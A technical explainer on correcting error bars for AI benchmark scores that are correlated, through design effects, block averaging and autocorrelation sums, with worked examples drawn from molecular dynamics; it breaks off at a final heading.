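# Block averaging and autocorrelation corrections for error bars on AI evaluation scores

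## Why correlated scores make error bars too narrow

Block averaging and autocorrelation corrections are methods for putting an error bar on an average when the measurements depend on one another. They are commonly used in molecular dynamics, the computer simulation of moving atoms, where each snapshot closely resembles the one before it. AI evaluation scores are also correlated when evaluators ask a model the same question several times, score every turn of a long conversation, or write dozens of questions from one template. Evaluators often still compute the error bar with a formula that assumes the scores are independent. The resulting error bar is usually too narrow, in some measured cases by a factor of three.

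### What the usual error bar assumes

A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as questions to answer or software bugs to fix. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and a score is the number a grader assigns to that run, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model attempts 400 tasks once each and passes 280, its pass rate is 70%, which is the average of 400 ones and zeros.

The standard error is the standard deviation that the average score would show if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times. It differs from the standard deviation of the scores themselves, which describes how much single scores vary and does not shrink as data accumulate. For n independent scores with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n. For pass/fail scores with pass rate p, this becomes √(p(1−p)/n). With the 70% pass rate and 400 scores here, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points.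 A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, from 65.5% to 74.5%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way should contain the true value. Grossfield, Patrone and colleagues (2019), in *Best Practices for Quantification of Uncertainty and Sampling Quality in Molecular Simulations*, recommend printing the 95% interval, because many readers take an error bar at face value and an interval of one standard error to each side contains the true value only 68% of the time.

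"Repeated the whole evaluation" could mean running the same 400 tasks again, so that only the randomness of each run changes, or running 400 new tasks of the same kind. The target quantity, which the error bar is meant to describe, is success on these 400 tasks in the first case and success on tasks like these in the second, so the two cases need different error bars from the same data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the second view and treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, likewise treats a result as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. The calculations below follow this view unless otherwise noted.

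### Every pair of scores counts

The formula s/√n is a special case. Deserno (2019), in *Analytical expressions for the blocking error of exponentially correlated Gaussian data*, derives the general one in a few lines. Write the scores as x₁, …, xₙ and their average as x̄. Then

Var(x̄) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where both sums run from 1 to n. The covariance of two scores is the expected product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to come out high together and low together, and zero if they are independent. The covariance of a score with itself is its variance, σ².

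It helps to picture an n-by-n table with one cell for each pair. The n cells on the diagonal each hold σ², and together they contribute σ²/n to the variance of the average. That is the whole of the usual formula. The other n(n−1) cells hold the covariances between different scores, and the usual formula sets every one of them to zero. If all scores have the same variance, and r̄ is the average correlation over those off-diagonal cells (a correlation being a covariance divided by σ²), the sum becomes

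Var(x̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n−1) r̄]

The factor n−1 makes the problem serious. With 1,000 scores, an average correlation of 0.001 would be too small to see in any plot of the data, yet it doubles the variance because there are 999,000 off-diagonal cells to add up.

The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give the same standard error:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n−1) r̄]

The correct standard error is then σ/√n_eff.

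Positive correlation also narrows error bars in a second, smaller way. Correlated scores lie closer to their own average than independent scores would, so the observed variance s² underestimates σ², on average by the factor 1−r̄. This hardly matters in a large benchmark, but it matters a great deal in ten runs of a single task, because those runs contain no information about how much scores differ between tasks.

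In most evaluation data, the correlations in the table are arranged in one of two ways, which behave very differently as n grows.

### Scores in groups

Suppose the scores fall into groups of m, such as m runs of each task. Any two scores from the same group have correlation ρ, and scores from different groups are independent. Each score then has m−1 correlated partners, and the bracket above becomes

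design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρ

The term "design effect" comes from survey research, where interviewing several members of one household also produces correlated data. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a study of patients grouped by medical practice, describes the two limits. The effective size is the number of patients if those in the same practice are no more alike than patients in general, and it falls to the number of practices if they are identical, because a second patient from the same practice then adds no information.

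The correlation ρ is the intraclass correlation, and it has a second meaning that explains where it comes from. Write each score as the overall mean, plus a part that belongs to the group, plus a part that belongs to the single run. For repeated runs of a task, the group part is how easy that task is for the model and the other part is luck. Two runs of the same task share the first part and nothing else, so their covariance is the variance between groups, σ_b². Dividing by the total variance gives

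ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_w² is the variance within groups. The correlation between two runs of a task is therefore also the share of the variance that lies between tasks. With k tasks and m runs of each, the variance of the average splits as

Var(x̄) = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, because the first depends on the number of tasks.

If the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.7, ten runs of one task have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so they are equivalent to 10/7.3 = 1.37 independent runs. A hundred runs are equivalent to 1.42, and the limit for any number of runs is 1/ρ, or 1.43. With 100 tasks, ten runs of each produce 1,000 scores, which are equivalent to only 137 independent scores, compared with 100 from a single run of each task.

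A ρ of 0.7 is high but realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA (questions that need reasoning and tools) and FRAMES (questions that need facts from several documents). The intraclass correlation, ρ, ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest level, where it got 6.6% right. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may fall outside these ranges because ρ depends on both the model and the tasks. For reference, Miller works through a case in which the chance of passing is spread evenly over the tasks from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6, so ρ is one third.

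It is easy to use the wrong formula, and the same paper does so at first. Mustahsan and colleagues give the standard error of a pass rate over T runs of n tasks as √(p(1−p)/(Tn)), which counts every run as independent. Some pages later they give the correct formula, which has two terms. At 64 runs per task and ρ = 0.7, the design effect is 45.1, so the first formula would give an error bar 6.7 times too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

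Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high intraclass correlation as desirable because it means that an agent behaves consistently from run to run, but it also means that extra runs of the same task do little to narrow the error bar. The meaning of the correlation also depends on how the groups are defined. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also computes it from repeated agent runs, but there the groups are different configurations of an agent attempting one task, so the variance between groups is what the experiment is designed to measure. That value cannot be used in the design effect for a benchmark average, even though the paper's reliability formula also has 1+(n−1)ρ in its denominator.

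Prompts that share a template can form a group, just as repeated runs can. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers tests that try to provoke harmful output with prompts built from a modest number of templates. If each template yields 25 prompts and ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. A weak correlation in large groups can therefore reduce the effective sample size as much as a strong one in small groups. Because the design effect depends on group size, a published value does not carry over to a study with a different group size, though a published ρ might.

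Miller measured the damage on real data with a method that needs no assumption of equal correlation. Clustered standard errors keep the within-group cells of the covariance table and fill each one with the product of the two observed deviations from the average. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. Since all MGSM groups have ten members, the design effect formula runs backwards here: 1.88² is about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 and makes the 2,500 questions worth roughly 700. (*evalci* attributes Miller's threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same question. It came from questions about a shared passage.)

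### Scores in a series

Suppose the scores have an order, as the steps of an agent's work do, and each score is more like its neighbours than like distant scores. The autocorrelation at lag t, written r_t, is the correlation between scores t places apart.

Using a single r_t for the whole series assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change from beginning to end. The correlation between the 5th and 8th scores is then the same as between the 905th and 908th. Grossfield and colleagues justify this assumption for simulations that have reached a steady state. They also warn that if a quantity is mostly rising or falling over the run, neither its average nor its error bar is reliable. Evaluation scores may break the assumption in this way if an agent's context window fills up or someone updates the model halfway through a month of testing.

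Under stationarity the covariance table has equal values along each diagonal. There are 2(n−t) cells at lag t, and Deserno's sum becomes

Var(x̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − t/n) r_t]

with t running from 1 to n−1. If the correlations fade quickly compared with the length of the series, the term t/n hardly matters, and the bracket settles at a constant,

g = 1 + 2 Σ r_t

This is the variance inflation factor, which physicists call the statistical inefficiency. The effective sample size is n/g.

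The simplest way for correlation to fade is by a constant factor per step, so that r_t = cᵗ, where c is the correlation between neighbours. Summing the geometric series gives

g = (1+c)/(1−c)

*An effective introduction to the Markov Chain Monte Carlo method* (Wang, 2022) uses an example that shows why such decay is natural. People move between two cities with fixed yearly probabilities, 0.1 one way and 0.8 the other. Whatever the starting populations, their distance from the eventual balance shrinks to one tenth of its previous value each year, because 1 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.1. An agent that is either on track or stuck could behave similarly. Suppose it gets stuck with probability 0.1 at each step and recovers with probability 0.2, each step depends on the past only through the step before it, and a step scores 1 when the agent is on track. Then c = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the correlation between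 scores one, two and three steps apart is 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, and so on.

With c = 0.7, g is 1.7/0.3 = 5.67. A series of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 176 independent ones, and 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 1,765. At either length, the naive error bar is too narrow by a factor of √5.67, or about 2.4.

So the same correlation of 0.7 has different effects in a group and in a series. In a group, the tenth run is as strongly correlated with the first as the second is, and the effective size cannot exceed 1.43 however many runs are added. In a series, the hundredth step is almost uncorrelated with the first, and the effective size keeps growing in proportion to n. A longer series can therefore make up for serial dependence, though it takes many more steps, while making up for grouped dependence requires more groups.

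The formula for g is accurate only for long series, and short series need the full sum. For ten steps with c = 0.7, Deserno's exact expression gives an inflation of 4.16 instead of 5.67, so the ten steps are equivalent to 2.4 independent scores rather than 1.8. At 1,000 steps, the correction changes the effective size by less than one. In practice, the harder problem is that the evaluator doesn't know c or whether the decay is geometric. Deserno notes that an unbiased estimate of the autocorrelation is hard to get, which is one reason physicists turned to block averaging, a method that estimates the error from the averages of long stretches of data.

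### When the naive error bar is too wide

Covariances between scores can also be negative. Grossfield and colleagues give the extreme case of the series 1, −1, 1, −1, …, in which each −1 cancels the 1 before it. The average over any even number of terms is exactly zero, which is far more precise than the average of independent values with the same spread. In the geometric formula, c = −0.5 gives g = 1/3, so the average of 1,000 scores is as precise as the average of 3,000 independent ones.

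Such series occur in evaluation data. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, computed 66 turn-by-turn measures on 202 conversations between people and chatbots. The average correlation between neighbouring turns ranged from 0.922, for a measure that accumulates over the conversation, to −0.393, for one that records the change in a text-compression measure from turn to turn. The negative value arises because when a quantity jumps up at one turn and then returns to normal, a large positive change is followed by a large negative one.

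Scores within a group can also be negatively correlated, for instance when a judge picks the better of two answers, so that one wins and the other loses. In groups of m, a common correlation cannot fall below −1/(m−1), because at that value the design effect is already zero and the average does not vary. When ρ is negative, it can no longer be read as a share of variance.

Overlooking negative correlation is less dangerous than overlooking positive correlation, because it makes the error bars too wide and leads the evaluator to claim too little. Most shared sources of variation, such as a hard task or a slow server, should also produce positive correlation.

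### Which data take which form

The order of scores matters if shuffling them would lose information. Independent runs of one task have no meaningful order, since the third run is no closer to the fourth than to the ninth, but they do form a group. So do prompts from one template, questions about one passage, and several responses to one prompt. Kaur cites the safety report for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, in which evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. If correlation within prompts is the only dependence and is not negative, the effective sample size for the rate of harmful responses is between 328 and 1,640, but the report lacks the information needed to determine where. Tasks that share a session, meaning they use the same servers, tools and software at the same time, also form a group to the extent that a fault in any of these affects them all.

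Turns of a conversation, steps of an agent's run and daily measurements of the same system do have a meaningful order. They are serial.

Many evaluations produce scores that are both grouped and serially correlated. If a team runs a model through the same benchmark every night for a month, the thirty runs of each task form a group, and the thirty nightly averages form a series in which a week of server problems can lower several consecutive averages. Conversations combine the two forms even more closely, because consecutive turns resemble each other and all turns of a conversation share its topic, user and general level. In Schessl's data, differences between conversation averages accounted for 40.3% of the variation in a label for manipulative replies, far more than the roughly 3.5% that serial correlation of the strength typical for that label would have produced by itself. The exact share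 should not be generalized, because four people supplied all the conversations and one of them supplied 79% of the turns. Schessl also does not claim that the share isolates the effect of the conversation.

Even a small amount of variance between conversations can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose that 10% of the variance lies between conversations, and that the correlation in the rest decays within each one with c = 0.7. The correlation between two turns t places apart is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7ᵗ, which falls towards 0.1 instead of zero. A thousand turns of one conversation are worth about 9.5 independent turns, compared with 176 if there were no variance between conversations, and even an endless conversation is worth no more than ten. The evaluator can't detect this from one conversation alone, because its turns vary around its own average and don't show how far that average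 is from those of other conversations.

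## Block averaging as molecular dynamics uses it

In molecular dynamics, researchers often have only one long series of data. The program starts from one arrangement of atoms, then repeatedly computes the forces between them and moves every atom a tiny distance, often millions of times. At regular intervals it saves a snapshot, called a frame. BLOPIG's *Estimating uncertainty in MD observables using block averaging* explains that each frame depends on the one before it, so the frames are not independent samples.

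Physicists accept this dependence because they have no easier way to get the average they want. That average is the mean of some quantity, such as the distance between two atoms, over every arrangement the atoms could take at a given temperature, with each arrangement weighted by its probability. Computing it directly would require solving an integral with six dimensions for every atom. Bussi and Tribello (2018), in *Analyzing and biasing simulations with PLUMED*, instead use the ergodic theorem to estimate the same mean by averaging over the frames of one long simulation.

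The scatter of the averages over many repeated simulations would show the error directly, but at many times the cost. Janke (2002), in *Statistical Analysis of Simulations*, notes that physicists in practice estimate the error from the measurements within a single simulation. (Janke's lectures concern Monte Carlo simulations, which change a system by random moves instead of computed forces. The resulting series has the same kind of dependence.)

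Bussi and Tribello show that the usual formula can badly underestimate the variance of an average when the data are correlated. They averaged each of 50,000 sets of 20 independent random numbers, and the averages had variance σ²/20, as the formula predicts. They then did the same with 50,000 sets of 20 correlated values. A curve with variance σ², the variance of a single value, fit these averages much better than one with σ²/20, so averaging 20 neighbouring values had hardly reduced the variance.

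### The pairing procedure

The standard remedy is block averaging, which Deserno credits to a 1989 paper by Flyvbjerg and Petersen, *Error estimates on averages of correlated data*. Weigel and Janke (2010), in *Error estimation and reduction with cross correlations*, trace the idea back further, to the physicist Kenneth Wilson and the renormalization group, a set of techniques for studying a physical system at coarser and coarser scales. The procedure for a series of n values is short:

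1. Compute the naive standard error, s/√n.
2. Replace the first two values by their average, the next two by theirs, and so on, which leaves n/2 values.
3. Compute the naive standard error of the shorter series, as if its values were independent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only a few values remain.
5. Plot the standard errors against block length and read off the height at which the curve levels out.

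After one pairing each value is the average of a block of two original values, after two pairings a block of four, and so on. With k blocks whose averages are B₁, …, B_k, the standard error in step 3 is

SE = √[ Σ (Bᵢ − x̄)² / (k(k−1)) ]

Block lengths do not have to be powers of two. Janke cuts the series into equal blocks of any chosen length and drops a few values if the series does not divide evenly. Doubling the block length is convenient because each round reuses the averages from the previous round.

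For independent data the curve is flat from the start, apart from noise. For positively correlated data it starts too low, rises as the blocks lengthen, and levels off at a plateau once the blocks are long enough to be nearly independent. The height of the plateau is the estimated standard error of the average. The squared ratio of this standard error to the naive one estimates the variance inflation factor g.

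### Why pairing raises the estimate

The mean of the pair averages is the same as the mean of all the values, so pairing does not change the true variance of that mean. It changes only the estimate of that variance.

Let each value have variance σ², and let γ₁ be the covariance between neighbours. The variance of a pair average is

Var((x₁ + x₂)/2) = (σ² + σ² + 2γ₁)/4 = (σ² + γ₁)/2

The naive formula divides this variance by the number of pairs, n/2, and gives (σ² + γ₁)/n, compared with σ²/n before pairing. The squared standard error grows by γ₁/n because the variance of the pair averages includes the covariance within each pair, which the formula left out before.

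The next pairing brings in covariances at longer lags. Taking one value from each of two neighbouring pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), gives four combinations, one at lag 1, two at lag 2 and one at lag 3, so the covariance between the pair averages is (γ₁ + 2γ₂ + γ₃)/4. *Standard error estimation by an automated blocking method* (Jonsson, 2018) proves that the same rule holds at every step: pairing raises the expected squared standard error by the covariance between neighbouring blocks divided by the number of blocks. The estimate does not change if that covariance is zero and falls if it is negative, so for a series that tends to alternate between high and low values, the estimate approaches its plateau from above.

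The naive formula includes only the n diagonal cells of the n-by-n table of covariances. Block averaging with blocks of length b includes n/b squares along the diagonal, each b cells wide, which cover every pair of values in the same block. It leaves out pairs of values in different blocks. If correlation fades within a few steps, the only omitted pairs that matter are those close to a boundary between blocks, so the covariance left out at each boundary is about the same whatever the block length. Doubling the block length halves the number of boundaries and therefore roughly halves the missing covariance.

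Jonsson proved that the missing part can become as small as one likes if the series is stationary and the covariance between two values falls to zero as the lag grows. The series must also be long enough for the necessary number of pairings.

### How uncertain each estimate is

Longer blocks leave fewer of them, so the estimate becomes noisier as its bias shrinks. Suppose the k block averages are independent and roughly normally distributed. Then (k−1) times their observed variance, divided by their true variance, follows the chi-squared distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom, which has mean k−1 and variance 2(k−1). The relative error of the observed variance is therefore √(2/(k−1)). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the relative error of the standard error is about

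1/√(2(k−1))

This comes to 9% for 64 blocks, 18% for 16 and 41% for 4. The formula gives 71% for two blocks, which is too large for the approximation to be reliable, but an estimate from two blocks is of little use anyway.

The formula underestimates the error in the estimates at the left end of the curve, where the blocks are still correlated. This matters little in practice, because those estimates are wrong mainly due to bias. But their small calculated errors can mislead, as the next example shows.

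### An example with 1,024 values

Deserno worked out what block averaging should give when the correlation fades geometrically, so that programmers could test their software against a known answer. Janke had derived the same expression in 2002. If c is the correlation between neighbours, the squared standard error from blocks of length b, divided by the naive one, has the expected value

R(b) = (1+c)/(1−c) − (2c/b)(1−cᵇ)/(1−c)²

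The first term is g for a long series, and the second is the part that block averaging still misses at length b. With c = 0.8 this becomes

R(b) = 9 − 40(1 − 0.8ᵇ)/b

For a series of 1,024 values, setting b = 1,024 gives the exact variance of the average, which is 8.96 times the naive estimate. The naive standard error is therefore too small by a factor of 2.99, and the 1,024 values are equivalent to about 114 independent ones.

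| Block length b | Number of blocks k | Estimated variance ÷ naive variance | Estimated standard error ÷ true standard error | Correlation between neighbouring blocks | Random error of the standard error, 1/√(2(k−1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 33% | 0.80 | 2% |
| 2 | 512 | 1.8 | 45% | 0.72 | 3% |
| 4 | 256 | 3.1 | 59% | 0.56 | 4% |
| 8 | 128 | 4.8 | 73% | 0.36 | 6% |
| 16 | 64 | 6.6 | 86% | 0.18 | 9% |
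| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 93% | 0.08 | 13% |
| 64 | 16 | 8.4 | 97% | 0.04 | 18% |

The first pairing raises the ratio by 0.8, the correlation between neighbours, which matches the derivation. The correlation between pair averages is still 0.72. The correlation between blocks doesn't fall below 0.2 until the blocks are 16 steps long, more than three times the roughly 4.5 steps over which the correlation between individual values falls by a factor of e (about 2.7).

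In the first row, the estimated standard error is one third of its true value, even though its calculated random error is only 2%. In the last row, the bias has fallen to 3%, but with only 16 blocks, the estimate is uncertain by about 18%.

The third and fourth columns give expected values, and estimates from a single series of 1,024 values would scatter around them. The expected standard error rises by only 4% from b = 32 to b = 64, far less than the random error of either estimate, so on a real plot the curve could rise, fall or stay level there. The plateau is clear in theory, but with this much data it is a region where any further rise is too small to distinguish from noise.

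A longer series makes the plateau easier to see. The tutorial for pyblock, a Python library for block averaging, applies the method to 65,536 artificial values. Each value is the sum of 64 neighbouring random numbers, divided by ten, so values up to 63 places apart share some random numbers. The tutorial does not give the true standard error, but we can calculate it from how the values were made. Apart from a few at the ends, each random number appears in 64 sums and so has a total weight of 6.4, which makes the true standard error 6.4/√65,536, or 0.025. The naive estimate is 0.0031, about eight times too small.

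Block averaging works well on this series. The estimate is 0.0224 with 512 blocks, 0.0245 with 256 and 0.0244 with 128. The library's rule selects 64 blocks, which gives 0.0267 with a random error of 0.0024, so the estimate is within one random error of the true value. With two blocks the estimate is 0.0589, more than twice the true value. Even with 65,536 values, it is easy to read the plateau too early. The tutorial's text puts it at about 0.022, which is 12% too low and matches the point where the curve is still bending.

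### Summing the autocorrelations directly

The other route to the same error bar skips the blocks and computes g from its definition, 1 + 2Σr_t. The evaluator estimates the autocorrelation at each lag, adds the estimates up, and divides n by the resulting g. To estimate r_t, multiply each value's deviation from the average by the deviation of the value t places later, add up these products, and divide by the sum of the squared deviations:

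r̂_t = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ₊ₜ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The sum of r̂_t cannot run over every available lag, because the estimate of g would then be exactly zero for any data. Deviations from the average add up to zero, so the square of their total is also zero. Expanding that square gives the sum of squared deviations plus twice the sum of the products at every lag. Dividing by the sum of squared deviations gives 1 + 2Σr̂_t = 0, and the left side is the estimate of g.

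An evaluator therefore has to stop the sum at some lag M, late enough to include most of the real correlation but early enough to limit the noise. In the example with c = 0.8 and 1,024 values, the estimated autocorrelation at a long lag has a standard deviation of about 0.07, even though its true value is almost zero. By lag 20 the true autocorrelation is 0.012, and the noise is nearly six times as large. The terms after lag 20 should together add only about 0.09 to a g of 9, so including them gains little.

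Janke shows that the estimate of g gets noisier as the sum includes more lags. For a sum cut off at lag M, the relative error of the estimate is about √(2(2M+1)/n). In this example, it is 33% with M = 27 and nearly 90% with M = 200. Shirts and Chodera (2008) also warn in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* that noise makes using the formula directly problematic, and they point to several standard procedures that stabilize it.

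Janke describes a common rule for choosing the cut-off, which in terms of g is to keep adding lags until M is at least three times the current estimate of g. With c = 0.8 and no noise, the sum would stop at lag 27, where the estimate is 8.98 instead of 9. Janke also describes an alternative that sums the short lags and fits an exponential curve to the rest. Weigel and Janke criticize such schemes in general because they find them computationally demanding and hard to automate, and the accuracy of the result tedious to establish.

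The direct estimate of g is biased downwards when the series is short. It measures deviations from the series' own average instead of the unknown true mean, which lowers each estimated covariance by roughly the variance of that average. The error is small at each lag but adds up over the sum. With 1,024 values and 27 lags, it lowers a g of 9 by about 0.4. With 100 values and the same 27 lags, the estimate would average roughly 5, while the true inflation for a series of that length is 8.6. The stopping rule can make the bias worse, because an estimate of g that is too small also ends the sum too soon.

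Block averaging has a similar bias, which Jonsson derives, but the k−1 in the standard error formula removes it once the blocks are independent. The remaining bias comes from the boundaries between blocks and shrinks only in proportion to 1/b, whereas the part missing from a cut-off sum shrinks geometrically with M. In the example, blocks of about 55 values would give the same random error as a sum over 27 lags, but they would underestimate the variance by 8%, compared with about 5% for the sum, including its bias from the unknown mean. These figures fit Janke's judgement that block averaging is somewhat less accurate but much more convenient.

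The two routes use the same covariances and should agree given enough data. Janke checked this on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The simulation of 256 magnets recorded the energy a million times, after discarding the first 200,000 rounds to let the system settle. Summing autocorrelations gave a g of about 54, and block averaging gave a consistent result. The million measurements were equivalent to about 18,500 independent ones. The autocorrelation decayed at a faster proportional rate at first than it did later, which Janke describes as typical of realistic models. Deserno's formula extends to such cases, since a mixture of several geometric decays gives the same mixture of the corresponding ratios.

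Shirts and Chodera also use g to thin their data, because their method for combining simulations needs uncorrelated inputs. They keep only about one frame in every g. When several quantities matter, they compute g for each and use the largest.

For a plain average score, discarding data is a mistake. If an evaluator kept every ninth value of the example series, about 114 would remain, but neighbouring ones would still have a correlation of 0.8⁹, or 0.13. Their average would have a standard error about 15% larger than the average of the full series. Replacing n with n/g in the standard error formula gives the right error bar for the average of all the values.

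### Several definitions of the autocorrelation time

Software and papers often report an "autocorrelation time" instead of g, but the definition varies. Janke defines it as ½ + Σr_t, as do Weigel and Janke, so g is twice the autocorrelation time. Shirts and Chodera leave out the ½, so g is 1 + 2τ, where τ is their autocorrelation time. The lecture notes *Resampling Techniques, Bootstrap and Blocking* and the University of Illinois' *Statistics Formulas* use 1 + 2Σr_t, so their autocorrelation time equals g. Another definition, the exponential autocorrelation time, is the number of steps the correlation takes to fall by a factor of e.

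In the example with c = 0.8, these definitions give 4.5, 4, 9 and 4.48, in that order. Janke's definition and the exponential one give nearly equal values here because the decay is purely geometric, but they can differ in real data. Janke agrees that a definition giving zero for uncorrelated data is more intuitive, but finds that it has disadvantages in other formulas.

Mixing up the conventions changes the error bar by a factor of about √2. If a program reports 4.5 and the evaluator divides 1,024 by that number, the effective sample size is 228 instead of 114, and the error bar is too narrow by a factor of 1.4. If a program reports 9 and the evaluator doubles it, the error bar is too wide by the same factor. An evaluator can quickly check the convention by running the program on a long series of independent random numbers. The result will be near 0, ½ or 1, depending on which of the summed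 definitions the program uses.

### The same example as pass/fail scores

Deserno's title refers to Gaussian data, but the formula for R(b) depends only on variances and covariances, so it also holds for scores of zero and one. Suppose the earlier agent, which passes a step when it is on track and fails it when it is stuck, runs one job of 1,024 steps. If it gets stuck with probability 0.06 per step and recovers with probability 0.14, the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8 and the ratios in the table apply unchanged. The long-run pass rate is 0.14/(0.06 + 0.14), or 70%.

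The naive standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,024), or 1.4 percentage points, while the true one is 4.3 points. The 95% interval for an observed pass rate of 70% should therefore be about 62% to 78%, not 67% to 73%. If another agent scored 75% under the same conditions, the narrow interval would make it look clearly better, even though the two agents are hard to tell apart once the wider interval is used.

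To apply block averaging, the evaluator keeps the scores in step order and repeatedly averages adjacent pairs. After one pairing each value is 0, ½ or 1, and after six there are 16 pass rates, each from 64 consecutive steps. These rates should have a standard deviation of about 16.6 points, compared with 5.7 if the scores were independent. Dividing 16.6 by √16 gives a standard error of 4.1 points, close to the true 4.3. Shuffling the scores first would reduce the standard deviation of the 16 rates to about 5.7 points, and the method would then give the naive error bar.

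The direct route leads to a formula that Shirts and Chodera use for counts. They analysed recordings of a DNA molecule under tension, each with 50,000 length measurements, and counted how many fell into each of 50 ranges. Each measurement is either inside a given range or outside it, which is a pass/fail score in all but name. They multiplied the usual variance of such a count by g. For a pass rate p this gives

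SE = √( g p(1−p)/n )

Shirts and Chodera estimated g from the lengths themselves and used that value for every range. This shortcut is risky in evaluations, because converting graded scores to pass/fail marks changes their autocorrelation. If a normally distributed quality score has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring steps and the pass mark is its median, the correlation between neighbouring pass/fail marks is only 0.59. The g for a pass rate should therefore come from the pass/fail series.

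Block averaging is also less reliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If the neighbour correlation stays at 0.8 but the pass rate rises to 99%, the agent gets stuck with probability 0.002 per step and recovers with probability 0.198. The expected ratios are still those in the table, but 1,024 steps now contain only about two episodes in which the agent gets stuck, and most blocks of 64 consist entirely of passes. The block averages are far from normally distributed, and the uncertainty in the standard error is much larger than the 18% in the table. If the agent never gets stuck during the run, every block average is 1 and both the naive and the block-averaged standard errors are zero.

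## Choosing the block length when the series is short

The series of 1,024 steps was long enough for 16 blocks of 64. An agent run or a conversation often has only tens to hundreds of turns, too few for any block length to work well, because short blocks leave too much bias and long ones too much noise. Shao and Politis (2012), in *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap*, describe the same trade-off for block-based resampling methods and warn that different block lengths can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

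### Two hundred turns in eight blocks

Suppose an agent run has 200 turns and the evaluator cuts it into 8 blocks of 25. Write V(m) for the variance of the average of m consecutive scores, which is σ²R(m)/m in terms of the ratio R used earlier. Each block average has variance V(b) around the true mean. The block formula measures deviations from the series' own average, which itself has variance V(n), so the squared deviations of k blocks add up to k[V(b) − V(n)] on average. Dividing by k(k−1) gives

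expected squared standard error = [V(b) − V(n)] / (k − 1)

Jonsson derives the same expression with k in place of k−1. Subtracting V(n) makes little difference with 64 blocks, but it matters with eight.

With σ² = 1 and a correlation of c = 0.8 between neighbouring turns, R(25) is 7.41 and R(200) is 8.8. V(25) is then 0.296, and V(200), the true squared standard error, is 0.044. The formula gives (0.296 − 0.044)/7 = 0.036, which is 82% of the true value. So the estimated standard error is about 90% of the true one, with a random error of 1/√(2 × 7), or 27%.

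With c = 0.95 the ratio is R(b) = 39 − 760(1 − 0.95ᵇ)/b. V(25) is 0.681 and V(200) is 0.176, so the expected squared standard error is 0.072, or 41% of the truth, and the standard error is about 64% of what it should be. Schessl's most persistent conversation measure came close to such strong correlation. (These percentages are square roots of average variances. The average of the standard errors themselves is a few percent lower.)

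Other block lengths trade one error for the other:

| Block length | Number of blocks | Estimated ÷ true standard error, c = 0.8 | Estimated ÷ true standard error, c = 0.95 | Random error with independent blocks | Multiplier for a 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 77% | 45% | 16% | 2.09 |
| 20 | 10 | 88% | 59% | 24% | 2.26 |
| 25 | 8 | 90% | 64% | 27% | 2.36 |
| 40 | 5 | 94% | 74% | 35% | 2.78 |
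| 50 | 4 | 95% | 78% | 41% | 3.18 |

The last column comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the standard error being an estimate. With eight blocks there are 7 degrees of freedom, and the interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. If the blocks were independent, an interval using 1.96 would contain the true value only 91% of the time, and using 2.36 would restore 95%.

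The t multiplier corrects for noise in the standard error but not for bias. With c = 0.8, the eight-block t-interval contains the true value roughly 93% of the time, which most evaluators could accept. With c = 0.95, it contains the true value only about 80% of the time, because the standard error is too small on average and the t multiplier does not depend on c.

The t-interval is also wide. If the agent passes 70% of its turns and c = 0.8, the typical interval is 70% plus or minus 21 percentage points. That width mostly reflects real uncertainty, since the 200 turns carry only as much information as about 23 independent ones. With c = 0.95, they carry as much as fewer than six.

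Simulations confirm that the bias from short blocks can make error bars less reliable than the noise from having few blocks. Flegal and Jones (2008), in *Batch means and spectral variance estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo*, generated 2,000 series with c = 0.95 and computed 95% t-intervals from the first 1,000 steps of each. With blocks of about 10 steps, 61% of the intervals contained the true mean. This rose to 84% with blocks of 31 steps and 93% with blocks of about 100 steps, even though each series then had only about ten blocks. With c = 0.5, between 93% and 95% of the intervals contained the true mean at all three block lengths.

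### Rules of thumb and what they would require

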